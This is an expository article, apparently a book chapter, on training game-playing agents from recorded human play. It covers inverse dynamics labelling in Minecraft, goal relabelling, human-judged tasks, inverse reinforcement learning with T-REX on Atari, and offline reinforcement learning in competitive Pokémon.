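A level of Quake has an exit, so anyone can check whether a clone has reached it. In Minecraft, players choose their own goals in a randomly generated world of blocks, where they can dig, farm, fight or build a castle. People have posted huge numbers of videos of their play, but the videos rarely show which keys they pressed or state what they were trying to do. OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* introduced an inexpensive way to recover the keys, but recovering the goals has proved harder.

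### Recovering the key presses

OpenAI paid people to play Minecraft while a program logged their keyboard and mouse input. It used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a neural network that infers each action from the frames before and after it. Pearce and Zhu had written their inverse dynamics model for Counter-Strike by hand.

Inferring a player's actions from a recording is much easier than predicting what the player will do next. Suppose a player is standing a few steps from a tree. A policy has to predict the next action from only the frames so far, and that action depends on whether the player wants wood, which varies between players. The inverse dynamics model also uses the frames that follow. If the tree gets closer, the player pressed "forward". The model only has to learn how the game responds to each key, which is the same for everyone. In OpenAI's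 tests, it needed about a hundredth as much data as a policy did. On held-out recordings, it identified 90.6% of key presses correctly and accounted for 97% of the variance in mouse movement.

The team then searched the web for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. A filter removed segments with logos, footage of the player's face or other versions of the game, which left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labelled every frame with the player's predicted action. The team trained a policy with 500 million parameters on these labels by ordinary cloning, which took about nine days on 720 graphics cards.

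OpenAI could have paid for far fewer recordings. In a smaller experiment, clones crafted items only when the inverse dynamics model had trained on at least 10 hours of play, and training it on more than 100 hours brought little or no further gain. OpenAI estimates that the recordings it needed cost about $2,000. Paying people to record as much play as it got from the web would have cost millions.

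Researchers still use the method. *MOBA-VL* (2026) trained an inverse dynamics model on about 1,000 minutes of Honor of Kings, a team battle game, then used it to label about 24 hours of livestreams. The model receives 32 frames at a time and labels only the middle 16, so it has frames from before and after each action it labels. The player controlled the same character in all the recordings, which makes the task easier than labelling a mixture of characters with different abilities.

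### What the clone did without instructions

OpenAI tested the clone by placing it in new worlds for an hour at a time, without a goal or reward. It chopped down trees, turned the logs into planks and sometimes turned the planks into a crafting table, which players need to make most tools. It hunted animals, ate berries and mushrooms, killed zombies at night, swam, and took items from chests in villages. It also used pillar jumping, in which the player climbs by repeatedly jumping and placing a block underneath.

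The clone averaged 0.19 crafting tables per hour, while the paid players averaged 5.44. The clone never made tools. A plausible reason is that making a table takes a long sequence of actions with a common purpose. The people in the videos had a plan, but the clone only predicts what someone might do next after similar frames. Collecting logs requires less persistence, since a player who has started hitting a tree nearly always keeps hitting it.

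The offline metrics again predicted play poorly. After 7 of the 30 passes through the videos, the clone began to get worse at predicting the paid players' actions, but its play did not get worse. Its play without instructions stopped improving about a third of the way through training. But later versions learned more from the next stage than earlier ones did, so training had continued to improve the clone in some way that neither measure showed.

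### What each later stage added

OpenAI then fine-tuned the clone, training it further on two narrower sets of recordings. One set contained web videos with descriptions, such as "let's play episode 1", that suggested the start of a new game. The other came from paid players who had ten minutes to build a simple house. The table shows how much more the clone collected or made after each kind of fine-tuning than before.

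| | After early-game videos | After house-building recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 4.3 times | 7 times |
| Planks | 6.1 times | 59 times |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 times | 213 times |

Training on the early-game videos only strengthened skills the clone already had. After training on the house-building recordings, it also made wooden tools, mined stone with them and made stone tools. The players in these recordings all had the same goal, so a clone that copied the typical player pursued something like that goal. The recordings also included the exact key presses, which had to be inferred for the videos, and this may account for part of the difference.

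But 213 times the original rate is about 40 crafting tables an hour, more than seven times as many as the paid players made in ordinary play. The clone seems to have learned to make tables when the recorded players did, without learning that one is usually enough because players can reuse it.

In the last stage, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the clone to obtain a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. The researchers rewarded it for each item a player needs along the way, from logs to iron tools and diamonds. With these rewards, the policy no longer had to infer a goal from the recordings, which mainly supplied skills to start from. Reinforcement learning without the recordings made almost no progress. Cutting a single log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, so a program that attacks at random half the time has a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of cutting one, or about one in a quintillion.

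The agent trained by reinforcement learning from the original clone learned to build furnaces but never smelted iron. The agent trained from the clone fine-tuned on early-game videos progressed to making a diamond pickaxe. The table compares the second agent with paid players who had the same goal. The players' games lasted 20 minutes, but the table counts only what they obtained in the first ten.

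| Item obtained within ten minutes | Clone after all stages | Paid players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% of games | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The training took about 1.3 million games of ten minutes, or roughly 25 years of play. While the policy practises chopping trees, for example, it may forget how to use a furnace, because nothing rewards that skill yet. To preserve such skills, OpenAI penalised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy's probabilities and the original clone's. Without the penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 games, and the policy never got beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

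### Reading the controller off the screen

An inverse dynamics model needs recordings with logged inputs from the game it will label. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using videos in which the players display their controls. Some streamers show a small picture of a gamepad in a corner of the screen, with buttons that light up when pressed, a practice that was originally most common among people trying to finish games in record time. The researchers collected 71,000 hours of such videos from more than 1,000 games.

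A program located the gamepad overlay by comparing frames with about 300 pictures of common controllers. A network then read the buttons and joystick positions from pairs of consecutive frames. It was trained on 8 million artificial examples, made by pasting gamepads with random button presses onto game footage. On test recordings with known inputs, it read 96% of button states correctly and accounted for 84% of the variance in joystick positions. The recovered actions also contain other errors because the overlay lags slightly behind the player and some players reassign their buttons.

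As in VPT, too many idle frames made the policy do nothing too often, so Magne and colleagues kept only segments in which the player was acting at least half the time, which left 40,000 hours. They also covered the on-screen gamepad, because the policy could otherwise have predicted the player's actions from it, much as the driving network relied on the brake light. The finished policy uses a flow model to generate the next 16 actions from one frame. Giving it more than one past frame did not help.

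The researchers tested this policy on 30 tasks in 10 commercial games, including boss fights, platform jumping and reaching a set location. Without further training, it succeeded at a fair number of them in both 2D and 3D games. It did about as well in games that generate new levels each time as in games with fixed levels, which it might have memorised. But each game's success rate comes from only 15 attempts, so a measured rate of 50% would be uncertain by about 25 percentage points either way.

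To test transfer, Magne and colleagues left one game out of the training videos, fine-tuned the policy on a limited amount of play from that game, and compared it with an identical network trained only on that play. The earlier training raised the success rate by 10% on average in a dungeon crawler seen from above and by 25% in a 3D action role-playing game. These gains are relative, so a 25% gain would raise a success rate of 40% to 50%. With 30 hours of recordings of the role-playing game, the gain was 52% for combat and 25% for navigation but only 5% for tasks specific to that game, so the policy had learned skills that many games share.

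The policy did not have to learn how to choose a goal, because the researchers picked tasks in which the opening view was enough to suggest what to do. A player facing a boss in an arena will fight it, but a player looking at a Minecraft forest could have any of dozens of plans. The policy cannot follow instructions or plan far ahead, which may be part of why it did poorly in Malyshau's Quake test.

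Memorising a player's exact inputs would not have been enough for long tasks. When the researchers replayed a person's inputs from the same starting point, the game began to look different from the original session after about one minute if the inputs included joystick positions, and after about three minutes if they were only button presses. Tiny timing differences had built up, even in parts of the games that were supposed to be predictable.

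### Treating outcomes as goals

VPT's policy acts only on past frames, so a user cannot tell it what to do. OpenAI tried adding captions of what people said in their videos, which made the policy slightly steerable. *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) got better results with hindsight relabelling, which treats an outcome reached in the recording as if it had been the player's goal. If a player has a pile of dirt at the end of a minute of play, that minute becomes an example of how to get dirt, whether or not the player was trying to get it.

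The researchers described outcomes using MineCLIP, a network that converts Minecraft clips and written phrases into lists of numbers, so that a clip and a phrase describing it get similar lists. They picked random moments from each recording, for example frames 80, 230 and 300. The goal for frames 1 to 80 was the list for the 16 frames ending at frame 80, the goal for frames 81 to 230 was the list for the 16 frames ending at frame 230, and so on. They then fine-tuned VPT to predict each action from the frames so far and the current goal. Because the goal changes several times within a recording, the policy also learns to change course when a user gives it a new goal.

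Training the policy this way needed no written labels. To let users type instructions, the researchers trained a second, small network to turn text into the kind of list of numbers that MineCLIP produces for a clip. They spent a few hours writing descriptions for about 2,000 clips and added more examples automatically. The policy learned from 54 million frames, about a month of play. Paid players had produced 39 million of these frames, and VPT models had produced the rest. The computing cost was $60.

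When told what to collect, the resulting policy gathered 75 times as much dirt, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as much wood as VPT without instructions. It also gathered 3.3 times as much dirt and 4.4 times as much wood as the version of VPT that used captions, in half the time. Lifshitz and colleagues report that it reliably completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks.

Hindsight relabelling goes wrong when players reach an outcome by accident. Suppose 100 recorded players start at the edge of a field. Ninety walk across it, and nine of them fall through a hole into a cave. The other ten search a hillside for a cave, and six find one. Relabelling produces 15 examples of "how to reach a cave", and nine of them show someone walking across a field. A policy that has learned these frequencies will respond to a request for a cave by walking across the field 60% of the time and searching the hillside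 40% of the time. It will reach a cave in

0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 30%

of attempts. This is twice as often as the recorded players did, but half as often as if it always searched. The four players who searched in vain disappear from the examples entirely, because relabelling gives them the goal of reaching wherever they ended up.

STEVE-1 also uses a technique from image generation called guidance, which can partly correct this. Lifshitz and colleagues added it because the policy often ignored its goal and did what VPT usually does. In one in ten training examples they left out the goal, so the same network also learned what players do in general. In play, the program compares the probability of each action a with and without the goal g, and exaggerates the difference:

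q(a) ∝ p(a | o, g) × [p(a | o, g) / p(a | o)]^λ

By Bayes' rule, the fraction in brackets equals the chance of reaching the outcome after that action divided by the overall chance of reaching it. In the example, 15% of all players reached a cave, compared with 60% of those who searched and 10% of those who walked, so the fraction is 4 for searching and 2/3 for walking. With λ = 1, the policy searches 80% of the time and finds a cave in half its attempts. With λ = 5, it almost always searches. In the real experiments, values of λ between 5 and 7 worked best, and the policy collected 15 times as much wood with guidance as without it.

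Guidance makes the policy better at reaching an outcome, but the relabelled data still contain no evidence of whether any player wanted it. A goal given as a video clip can also include details the user doesn't care about. When given a clip of someone building a tower out of logs, the policy sometimes collected logs first and then built a small tower. A user who wanted a tower of any material could not have left the material out of the clip.

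Longer tasks also needed a person to divide them up. The policy almost never succeeded when asked directly for a tower or wooden planks. When the researchers asked it to gather the material first and then build or craft, it built a tower in 50% of attempts and made planks in 70%. Wording also affected how much it gathered. It collected an average of 9.2 blocks of dirt when told "get dirt", and 26.7 when given a list of similar phrases, including "dig hole" and "gather a ton of dirt".

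### Tasks that people have to judge

A program can count blocks of dirt, but it cannot easily measure whether a house suits its surroundings. BASALT, a competition first held in 2021, used four Minecraft tasks of this kind. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2021), by one of the competing teams, gives the official descriptions:

- Find a cave, and end the episode once inside it.
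- Build a beautiful waterfall in the mountains, then move to a good spot and take a scenic picture of it.
- Build a pen next to a village house, with two animals of the same kind inside.
- Build a new house in the style of the village and in a suitable place, without damaging the village.

The game gives no score for any of these tasks. Each team received the descriptions and 40 to 80 recordings of people attempting each task. *Learning Mobile Manipulation* (2022) notes that some recorded players did not complete the task, so plain cloning would copy their failures too. Teams could train for four days in total across the four tasks and collect up to ten hours of further human feedback.

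The organisers also supplied a clone trained on the recordings as a starting point. According to *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), in the waterfall task it had learned to go near waterfalls, presumably to take pictures of them, but it did not usually make one. The organisers suspect this is because placing water makes up a tiny share of the recorded actions. A player may place the water once and then spend a minute walking around to find a good view, so placing water is as rare in the recordings as the button presses that opened the door in Quake.

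The recordings may be even less informative about the conditions attached to a task. A player who is careful not to damage the village does not break anything, and a player who never thought about it may do the same. The written description states this condition, but plain cloning does not use the description.

Because the tasks have no score, the competition relied on human judges. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023), about the 2022 competition, describes how the organisers turned the judgements into a ranking with TrueSkill, which estimates a competitor's skill from wins and losses against others. With this method, judges can pick the better of two waterfalls without defining beauty. But the ranking is relative, so the best program in a weak field may still fail at the task.

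Teams could also train on comparisons. To let them test such methods without paying people, the organisers suggested simulating a judge in a simpler task with a known score, chopping trees. If two attempts have scores R₁ and R₂, the simulated judge prefers the first with probability

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If two attempts score 3 and 2, the judge prefers the first 73% of the time. The occasional wrong answers imitate the inconsistency of real judges. They also make the comparisons more informative, because their frequency indicates how far apart the scores are.

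### Language models that learn from recorded play

Recent projects start from a language model that can already interpret images and has learned a lot about games from text, then train it on recordings to use the controls. *SIMA 2* (2025), from Google DeepMind, fine-tuned a small version of the company's Gemini model mainly on human play in ten games and research environments, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

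The DeepMind team collected goals in two ways. Some players played freely and described their actions afterwards. The team notes that these descriptions have no causal link to what the player intended, because they were written in hindsight. Other players worked in pairs, with one watching and giving live instructions while the other controlled the character. These instructions came before the actions and helped to cause them, so a player who fell into a cave while looking for wood would still have the goal "find wood". However, the instructor chose the goal, and the other player might have chosen a different one.

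SIMA 2 also treats idle frames differently from most clones. The team deliberately added examples in which the player does nothing after finishing a task. Some of its tests count a task as complete only if the policy then stays still, because this is evidence that the policy recognised the goal and didn't just reach it by chance.

SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1. On average it came close to experienced human players, but it was clearly weaker than they were at combat and gathering resources. Without training on recorded play, the small Gemini model succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks and a larger one at only 7.0%.

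The team also tested SIMA 2 in Minecraft, a game the agent had not trained on. SIMA 2 completed at least some attempts at 26 of 50 kinds of task, compared with 2 for SIMA 1. People who had never played Minecraft succeeded in about 19% of first attempts on a sample of 16 of these tasks. The team warns against comparing the human and SIMA 2 results too closely, because people failed mostly by running out of time, while SIMA 2 failed mostly by exploring badly. SIMA 2 may also have had an advantage, since Gemini had learned about Minecraft from the web.

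Other teams add goals to recordings afterwards. *An Interactive Agent Foundation Model* (2024) used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to write instructions for VPT's paid recordings. It found that listing the changes in the player's inventory helped GPT-4V identify objects and actions correctly. In *Player-1*, a language model infers the goal from the complete list of actions and up to 12 pictures from across the recording. It then writes a reason for each action without access to later frames, so that the reason cannot depend on something the player had yet to discover. But the goal still comes from the whole recording. If the model wrongly infers that a player who fell into a cave had been looking for one, it may write sensible reasons for a search that never took place.

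*ZETA* (2026), which plays Grand Theft Auto V, learned the controls from about 2,000 hours of recorded play without set goals and another 2,000 hours in which players had tasks. Play without a set goal can still teach a policy how to drive a car, even if the driver's destination is unknown. For about 1,200 hours of the play with tasks, the developers added the current instruction, the reasoning behind the player's actions and a record of progress so far.

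The Chinese game company miHoYo and researchers from two universities presented a similar system called Gamer in November 2026. According to *miHoYo develops AI model that can play complex games* (Sada, 2026), Gamer receives five screen images a second and controls the keyboard and mouse. The Japanese news article *miHoYo、ゲームを遊ぶAIの研究成果を公開* (松本, 2026) describes three stages of training. A language model with 8 billion parameters first learned to predict actions from tens of thousands of hours of play. It then trained on recordings with added explanations of each action's purpose, and finally improved through reinforcement learning.

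The developers tested Gamer on parts of miHoYo's role-playing game Honkai: Star Rail that they had left out of its training. In two side quests, it reached 80.0% and 83.6% of the intermediate goals, such as going to a certain place or talking to a character. If a quest had ten such steps and each succeeded independently 80% of the time, the policy would complete the quest in about 11% of attempts. In seven mini-games, Gamer succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, compared with 17.1% for OpenAI's general model GPT-6.1-Sol. Training on games still makes a large difference, but this comparison does not separate the effect of the recordings from that of reinforcement learning.

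Skills learned from one game can also carry over to others, along with habits that do not fit the new game. *Lumine* learned only from Genshin Impact, yet it completed the first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, which takes about five hours, without further training. In Wuthering Waves, it sometimes misread the on-screen prompt to press F as E and used a combat skill instead of interacting with an object. In Honkai: Star Rail, which has no jump, it tried to get around by jumping, as players do in Genshin Impact.

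## Atari and Pokémon: inferring or supplying the player's goal

Several of the Minecraft projects added goals to the recordings afterwards. A program can also try to infer a player's goal from the play itself. Suppose a platform game has ten levels, each a single corridor with a coin halfway along and an exit at the end, and a player finishes all ten and collects every coin. The player may want to reach the exits and pick up the coins only because they are in the way, or may want the coins and take each exit because the next level has another one. Both goals lead to the same key presses, so more recordings of these levels would not show which goal the player has. An eleventh level with its coin at the top of a ladder, away from the route to the exit, could show this, because a player who wants coins would climb the ladder and one who wants only the exits would run past it.

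### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They first worked out which rewards would make a given policy optimal. If the reward depends only on the situation the player is in, the condition, which Oh derives in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is that in every situation s the policy's action π(s) leads to future situations at least as valuable, on average, as any other action a does:

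Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here P is the probability that s′ comes next, and V(s′) is the total reward the player can expect from there on. Many rewards satisfy this condition, including one that is zero everywhere, because both sides are then zero whatever the player does. Researchers therefore add a second requirement to choose among them. One option, which IISc's *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists under maximum margin methods, is to pick the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the most.

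A program may not need the true reward to play well. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that their method performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. In the ten corridors, a program that wrongly concluded that the player wanted coins would still reach every exit, and the mistake would matter only in the eleventh level.

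People are not always optimal, so later methods mostly assume noisy rationality, in which better actions are more likely but not certain:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the total reward the player can expect after action a, and β describes how consistently the player picks the better actions. When β is 0, the player chooses at random, and when β is very high, the player almost always takes the best action. If climbing the ladder is worth 2 points more than running past and β is 1, the player climbs in e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 88% of attempts. If climbing is worth 4 points more and β is one half, the player still climbs in 88% of attempts. Doubling every reward doubles every Q, and halving β cancels the change, so we can infer only the product of β and Q from recordings. This ambiguity is mostly harmless, because doubling all the rewards does not change which outcomes the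 player prefers.

Systematic errors do more damage than random ones. Suppose the player wants the coin but notices the ladder on only one visit in ten. With β = 1, the model infers that climbing is worth 2.2 points less than running past (ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.2), as if the player disliked the coin. More recordings would only make this wrong answer look more certain. Chess players' predictable blunders cause the same problem.

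### Goals and errors

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat a policy as the joint result of a reward, which represents the player's goal, and a planner, which turns that goal into actions and includes all the player's biases. The table gives five reward-planner pairs for the player who collects the coins in the corridors but runs past the ladder.

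| Goal | How the player acts on it |
|---|---|
| Reach the exit | Plans well |
| Collect coins | Never looks up |
| None | Would make the same moves whatever the goal |
| Make exactly these moves | Always takes the next move with the highest reward |
| Stay away from the exit | Always picks the worst plan for the goal |

All five predict every recorded move. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward can produce any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Recording play on new levels does not help identify the player's reward, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the player would do in every situation.

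Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. Every pair of goal and planner has to reproduce the player's policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Two of the pairs in the table come close to this minimum: the player with no goal, and the player whose goal is to make exactly these moves. The first needs only the policy and a line or two of code. A sensible explanation also has to specify which moves were mistakes and how large they were, which probably makes it longer. Reversing both the goal and the planner, which turns the first row of the table into the last, adds almost nothing to the length, so comparing lengths cannot distinguish what a player wants from its opposite.

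The proof that "no goal" and "exactly these moves" are among the shortest explanations holds for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture based on informal evidence, such as how hard it is to quantify a human bias and how often people disagree about what is rational. Even if the conjecture were wrong for some player with a simple goal, the sensible explanation would be at best a few lines shorter than those two, which is a weak reason to choose it.

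Yet people regularly guess one another's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and suggest building such assumptions into the program. In a game, one might assume that players seldom lose on purpose, or that they make fewer mistakes in easy positions. A goal stated in advance or a player's opinion of which attempt went better can also help. Stating an opinion is also behaviour, so using it requires assuming that people usually mean what they say, but that is easier to defend than assuming that they play optimally.

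### T-REX: a reward from ranked games

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) used rankings as the extra evidence. Their method, T-REX, takes recordings sorted from worst to best and looks for a reward that explains the order. If the better games differ consistently from the worse ones, a program trained on this reward can go further in that direction than any of the recordings.

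For Atari, the method started from 12 recorded games, which form 66 pairs. A network received four frames at a time and returned a reward. The researchers trained it on 6,000 pairs of clips, each clip 50 to 100 observations long, with one from a better game and one from a worse one. The total rewards of the two clips give the probability that the first is better, by the same formula as for the simulated judge in BASALT, except that here the network has to learn the rewards.

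A reward of zero everywhere gives every pair a probability of one half and a penalty of ln 2, or 0.69. Any reward that puts most of the pairs in the right order does better, so the ranking rules out the zero reward, which satisfies Ng and Russell's condition trivially. In each pair, the clip from the better game started at least as late in its game as the other clip did, which encouraged the network to reward progress. The researchers covered the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the network could not read them. A second program then learned to play by ordinary reinforcement learning for 50 million frames, using the learned reward in place of the score.

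The demonstrators in the main test were programs at early stages of training, and the researchers ranked their games by the true score. The last column of the table gives the scores of a cloning method that, like T-REX, received only the images.

| Game | Best demonstration | Average demonstration | T-REX | Cloning from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 686 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 14.5 | 221 | 13 |
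| Enduro | 84 | 39.8 | 587 | 8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 6,742 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −6 | −15.6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 627 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 373 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 333 | 1,033 | 88 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and more than doubled its score in four. These results come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would score lower. The cloning method was also at a disadvantage because it had to infer the demonstrators' actions using an inverse dynamics model trained on random play.

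A high score also doesn't prove that the method found the right goal. Brown and colleagues checked the learned rewards on play much better than the demonstrations, and in five of the eight games the rewards rose with the true score. In Q*bert they did so only weakly. The program got its 32,346 points there by repeatedly luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won. In Hero, where the player has to find a way through a maze, blow up walls and rescue people, the program scored nothing.

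### Human players and human judges

Brown and colleagues also tried T-REX on recordings of human beginners, again with 12 games per title ranked by score.

| Game | Best beginner | Average beginner | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 1,275 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,360 | 818 | 551 |
| Q*bert | 875 | 440 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 290 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 2,864 | 20,000 |

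It far outscored the beginners in three games but failed in the two that involve mazes and competing aims, including Hero. In such games, a good recording differs from a bad one in many ways, and 12 recordings may be too few to tell which differences matter.

Ranking by score assumes that the players wanted points, so these tests cannot show whether T-REX could infer a different goal. In another test, paid workers watched pairs of the programs' games and picked the better performance. Six people judged each pair, and the majority agreed with the true score for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. Using these judgments, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. In Enduro, a racing game, the judges were least accurate and T-REX's score fell from 587 to almost zero. The workers had read a short description of each game's goal, so the researchers had partly supplied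 the goal in this test too.

The researchers also tried ranking recordings by date, on the assumption that a learner's later attempts are better. This worked about as well as the true ranking in most tests with simulated walking robots. It might suit a player like Diels, whose River Raid score more than doubled during the recordings, but it would misrank the recordings of someone who had grown bored and started experimenting.

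Rankings can't distinguish between two goals if the recorded runs always achieve them together. If the better runs through the ten corridors collect more coins and also reach more exits, a reward for either explains the ranking equally well. Distinguishing between them would require a ranked pair in which one run gets only the coin and the other reaches only the exit.

### Metamon: rebuilding what each player saw

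In competitive Pokémon, the rules already define what it means to win. Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) used that goal directly in Metamon, the project described in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*. Their data came from Pokémon Showdown, a website where people battle with teams they have designed. On each turn, both players simultaneously choose one of their active Pokémon's four moves or switch to another member of the team. The project studied the four oldest versions of the game, in which players see an opponent's Pokémon only when it enters the battle.

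The site stores battles as a spectator would see them, so the log omits some of what each player knew about their own team. To rebuild one player's view, a program follows the battle to the end and collects everything that both sides reveal. It fills in the rest of the player's team using statistics on what people usually choose, then adds the full team to every earlier turn while keeping hidden what the opponent had not yet revealed. In one battle, a Piloswine used only the move Earthquake, and the program filled in its other three moves as Avalanche, Stealth Rock and Stone Edge. The project reconstructed about 475,000 battles, going back to 2014. Each battle gives two views, and all the views together contain 38 million time steps.

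A wrong guess about the player's team can misrepresent why the player made a choice. If the real Piloswine had no better move than Earthquake, but the rebuilt recording gives it one, a sensible decision looks like a mistake. Grigsby and colleagues accept that working from a spectator's view causes this problem, though better guesses would reduce it.

When a Pokémon is asleep or paralysed, its player still picks a move, but the log may not show which. The researchers first filled these gaps with predictions from a small early clone, then later used a more accurate one. With the new labels, a cloned policy with 15 million parameters improved enough to overtake a 200-million-parameter policy trained on the old labels. The performance of the policies trained by reinforcement learning did not change measurably.

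### Imitation and offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning improves a policy using a fixed set of recordings, without letting it play during training. Metamon's version adds a second output to the network, the critic, which learns to predict the total future reward Q(h, a) if the player takes action a after the battle so far, h. The reward is 100 for a win and −100 for a loss, with small additions for things like dealing damage and recovering health. The policy then trains on the usual cloning loss, except that each recorded action has a weight w:

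L = −Σ w(h, a) ln π(a | h)

Plain cloning sets w to 1 for every action. One of Metamon's variants sets w to 1 if the critic's estimate for the action is higher than the average for what the policy would do, and to 0 otherwise. Suppose that in some position 70% of players make a safe switch and win 55% of the time, while 30% try a spectacular attack and win 45% of the time. A cloned policy learns to attack 30% of the time, so its average chance of winning is 52%. The variant keeps the switches because their 55% is above that average, and discards the attacks.

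This method is more selective than copying only the winners, who also make bad moves, and it can learn from the good moves of players who lost. The hindsight relabelling in STEVE-1 would turn a lost battle into an example of how to reach the losing position, whereas this method keeps the goal fixed and counts the loss as a failure.

Offline reinforcement learning beat plain cloning at all three network sizes when the policies played a smaller cloned opponent. Several ways of choosing the weights worked about equally well. Part of the advantage came from poor labels for hidden choices, which hurt only the clones. But the small clone trained with better labels still ranked below every policy trained by reinforcement learning, so the labels do not explain all of the advantage.

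The researchers then entered their policies anonymously in ranked battles against people. The 15-million-parameter clone, with the old labels, won 140 of 378 battles (37%). The 200-million-parameter policy, trained by offline reinforcement learning, won 221 of 446 (50%). Some of this gap is due to the difference in size. The figures may also understate the gap, because the site matches players of similar rating and the stronger policy probably faced harder opponents. By the site's estimate, the larger policy had a 41% to 58% chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent, depending on the version of the game.

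Adding millions of battles between programs raised this estimate to between 64% and 80%. The researchers estimated that this put the best policy in the top 10% of active accounts, and it briefly reached 31st place in the oldest version. These practice battles used deliberately odd teams so that a policy with memory could tell them from normal games. The researchers instead trained one policy further using realistic teams in battles against recent versions of itself. It beat its predecessor about 60% of the time but did not improve consistently against people. In recordings of its games, it seemed to play as if each human opponent were its predecessor.

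The policies sometimes made senseless choices in long battles, especially against rare teams or unusual strategies, which is consistent with covariate shift. Their most noticeable weakness had a simpler cause, which was that the input didn't include how many times each move could still be used. A Pokémon can use each move only a limited number of times, but the researchers left these counts out because the logs didn't record them reliably. They had assumed that the policies would never last long enough in a battle for the limits to matter.

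### Later Pokémon programs

Human recordings have since become a smaller share of the training data. In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) released more than 4 million rebuilt human recordings and 18 million from battles between programs. They call the human data invaluable for getting a policy started, but write that competitive strength often requires large-scale play between programs. UT-Austin-RPL's code and model page for *Metamon* attributes almost all of the project's later improvement to such battles. By May 2026, a system combining several Metamon policies had reached first place on the public ranking for the oldest version of the game.

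Progress against people was less even in the other versions. The page lists the 2025 policy's estimated chance of beating a random human opponent as 77%, 68%, 64% and 66% in the four oldest versions, compared with 82%, 70%, 63% and 64% for Kakuna, a general policy from December 2025. Kakuna was clearly ahead in all four when the programs played one another. The human ratings date from different periods, so small differences mean little, but the results fit the earlier finding that a program can improve against other programs without improving as much against people.

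*PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) moves further from imitation in the official doubles format, where each side has two Pokémon in play. Its networks learned first from human recordings and then from games against themselves. During play, the program also searches through possible turns. It won 59% of 150 best-of-three matches against people and at its peak entered the top 500. Without the search, its policy lost even to a simple program that looks only a short way ahead. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that its methods can beat a professional in the same format when both sides use one fixed team. When the method that did best with one team was trained on more teams, it became weaker and easier to exploit, but it played better with unfamiliar teams.

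### What a win leaves out

Rewarding wins assumes that the player's goal is to win, so anything that lowers the chance of winning counts as an error. In the example of the safe switch and the spectacular attack, some of the 30% who chose the attack may have misjudged the odds, while others may have known the odds and chosen it because it was more fun. The filter discards the attack in both cases. A cloned policy would have kept the attack at its recorded frequency, but it would not have distinguished the two reasons either.

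Players on Showdown have many motives: they may be trying out a new team, testing how an opponent reacts, or sticking with a favourite Pokémon that rarely wins. Grigsby and colleagues note that people save battles to study them, to share a funny outcome or to document a tournament, and that experienced players often use second accounts. Someone practising against an unfamiliar strategy may learn more from a loss than from an easy win, but the loss counts as −100 in the training data.

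Even if the goal is just to win, the numbers a programmer chooses to represent it can also reward delaying defeat. Metamon discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.999 per turn, so a loss ten turns from now counts as −100 × 0.999¹⁰ ≈ −99 points instead of −100. Delaying defeat by ten turns is therefore worth about 1 point, as much as knocking out one of the opponent's Pokémon. The reward for recovering health also encourages stalling. In hopeless positions, where a person can concede and start another battle, the policies did tend to use healing moves and never gave up, which Grigsby and colleagues admit can frustrate human opponents.

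The researchers found that the critic's predictions were accurate enough to identify lost positions, so the program could forfeit automatically. UT-Austin-RPL also offers a reward of 200 for a win and nothing for a loss, so losing late is no better than losing early. Both changes make the program behave more like people, but someone had to notice each difference and decide that it mattered. Choosing the recordings more carefully could also help. Players in an official tournament have a strong reason to win, so a reward for winning probably matches their aims better than those of someone trying out a new team on a second account.
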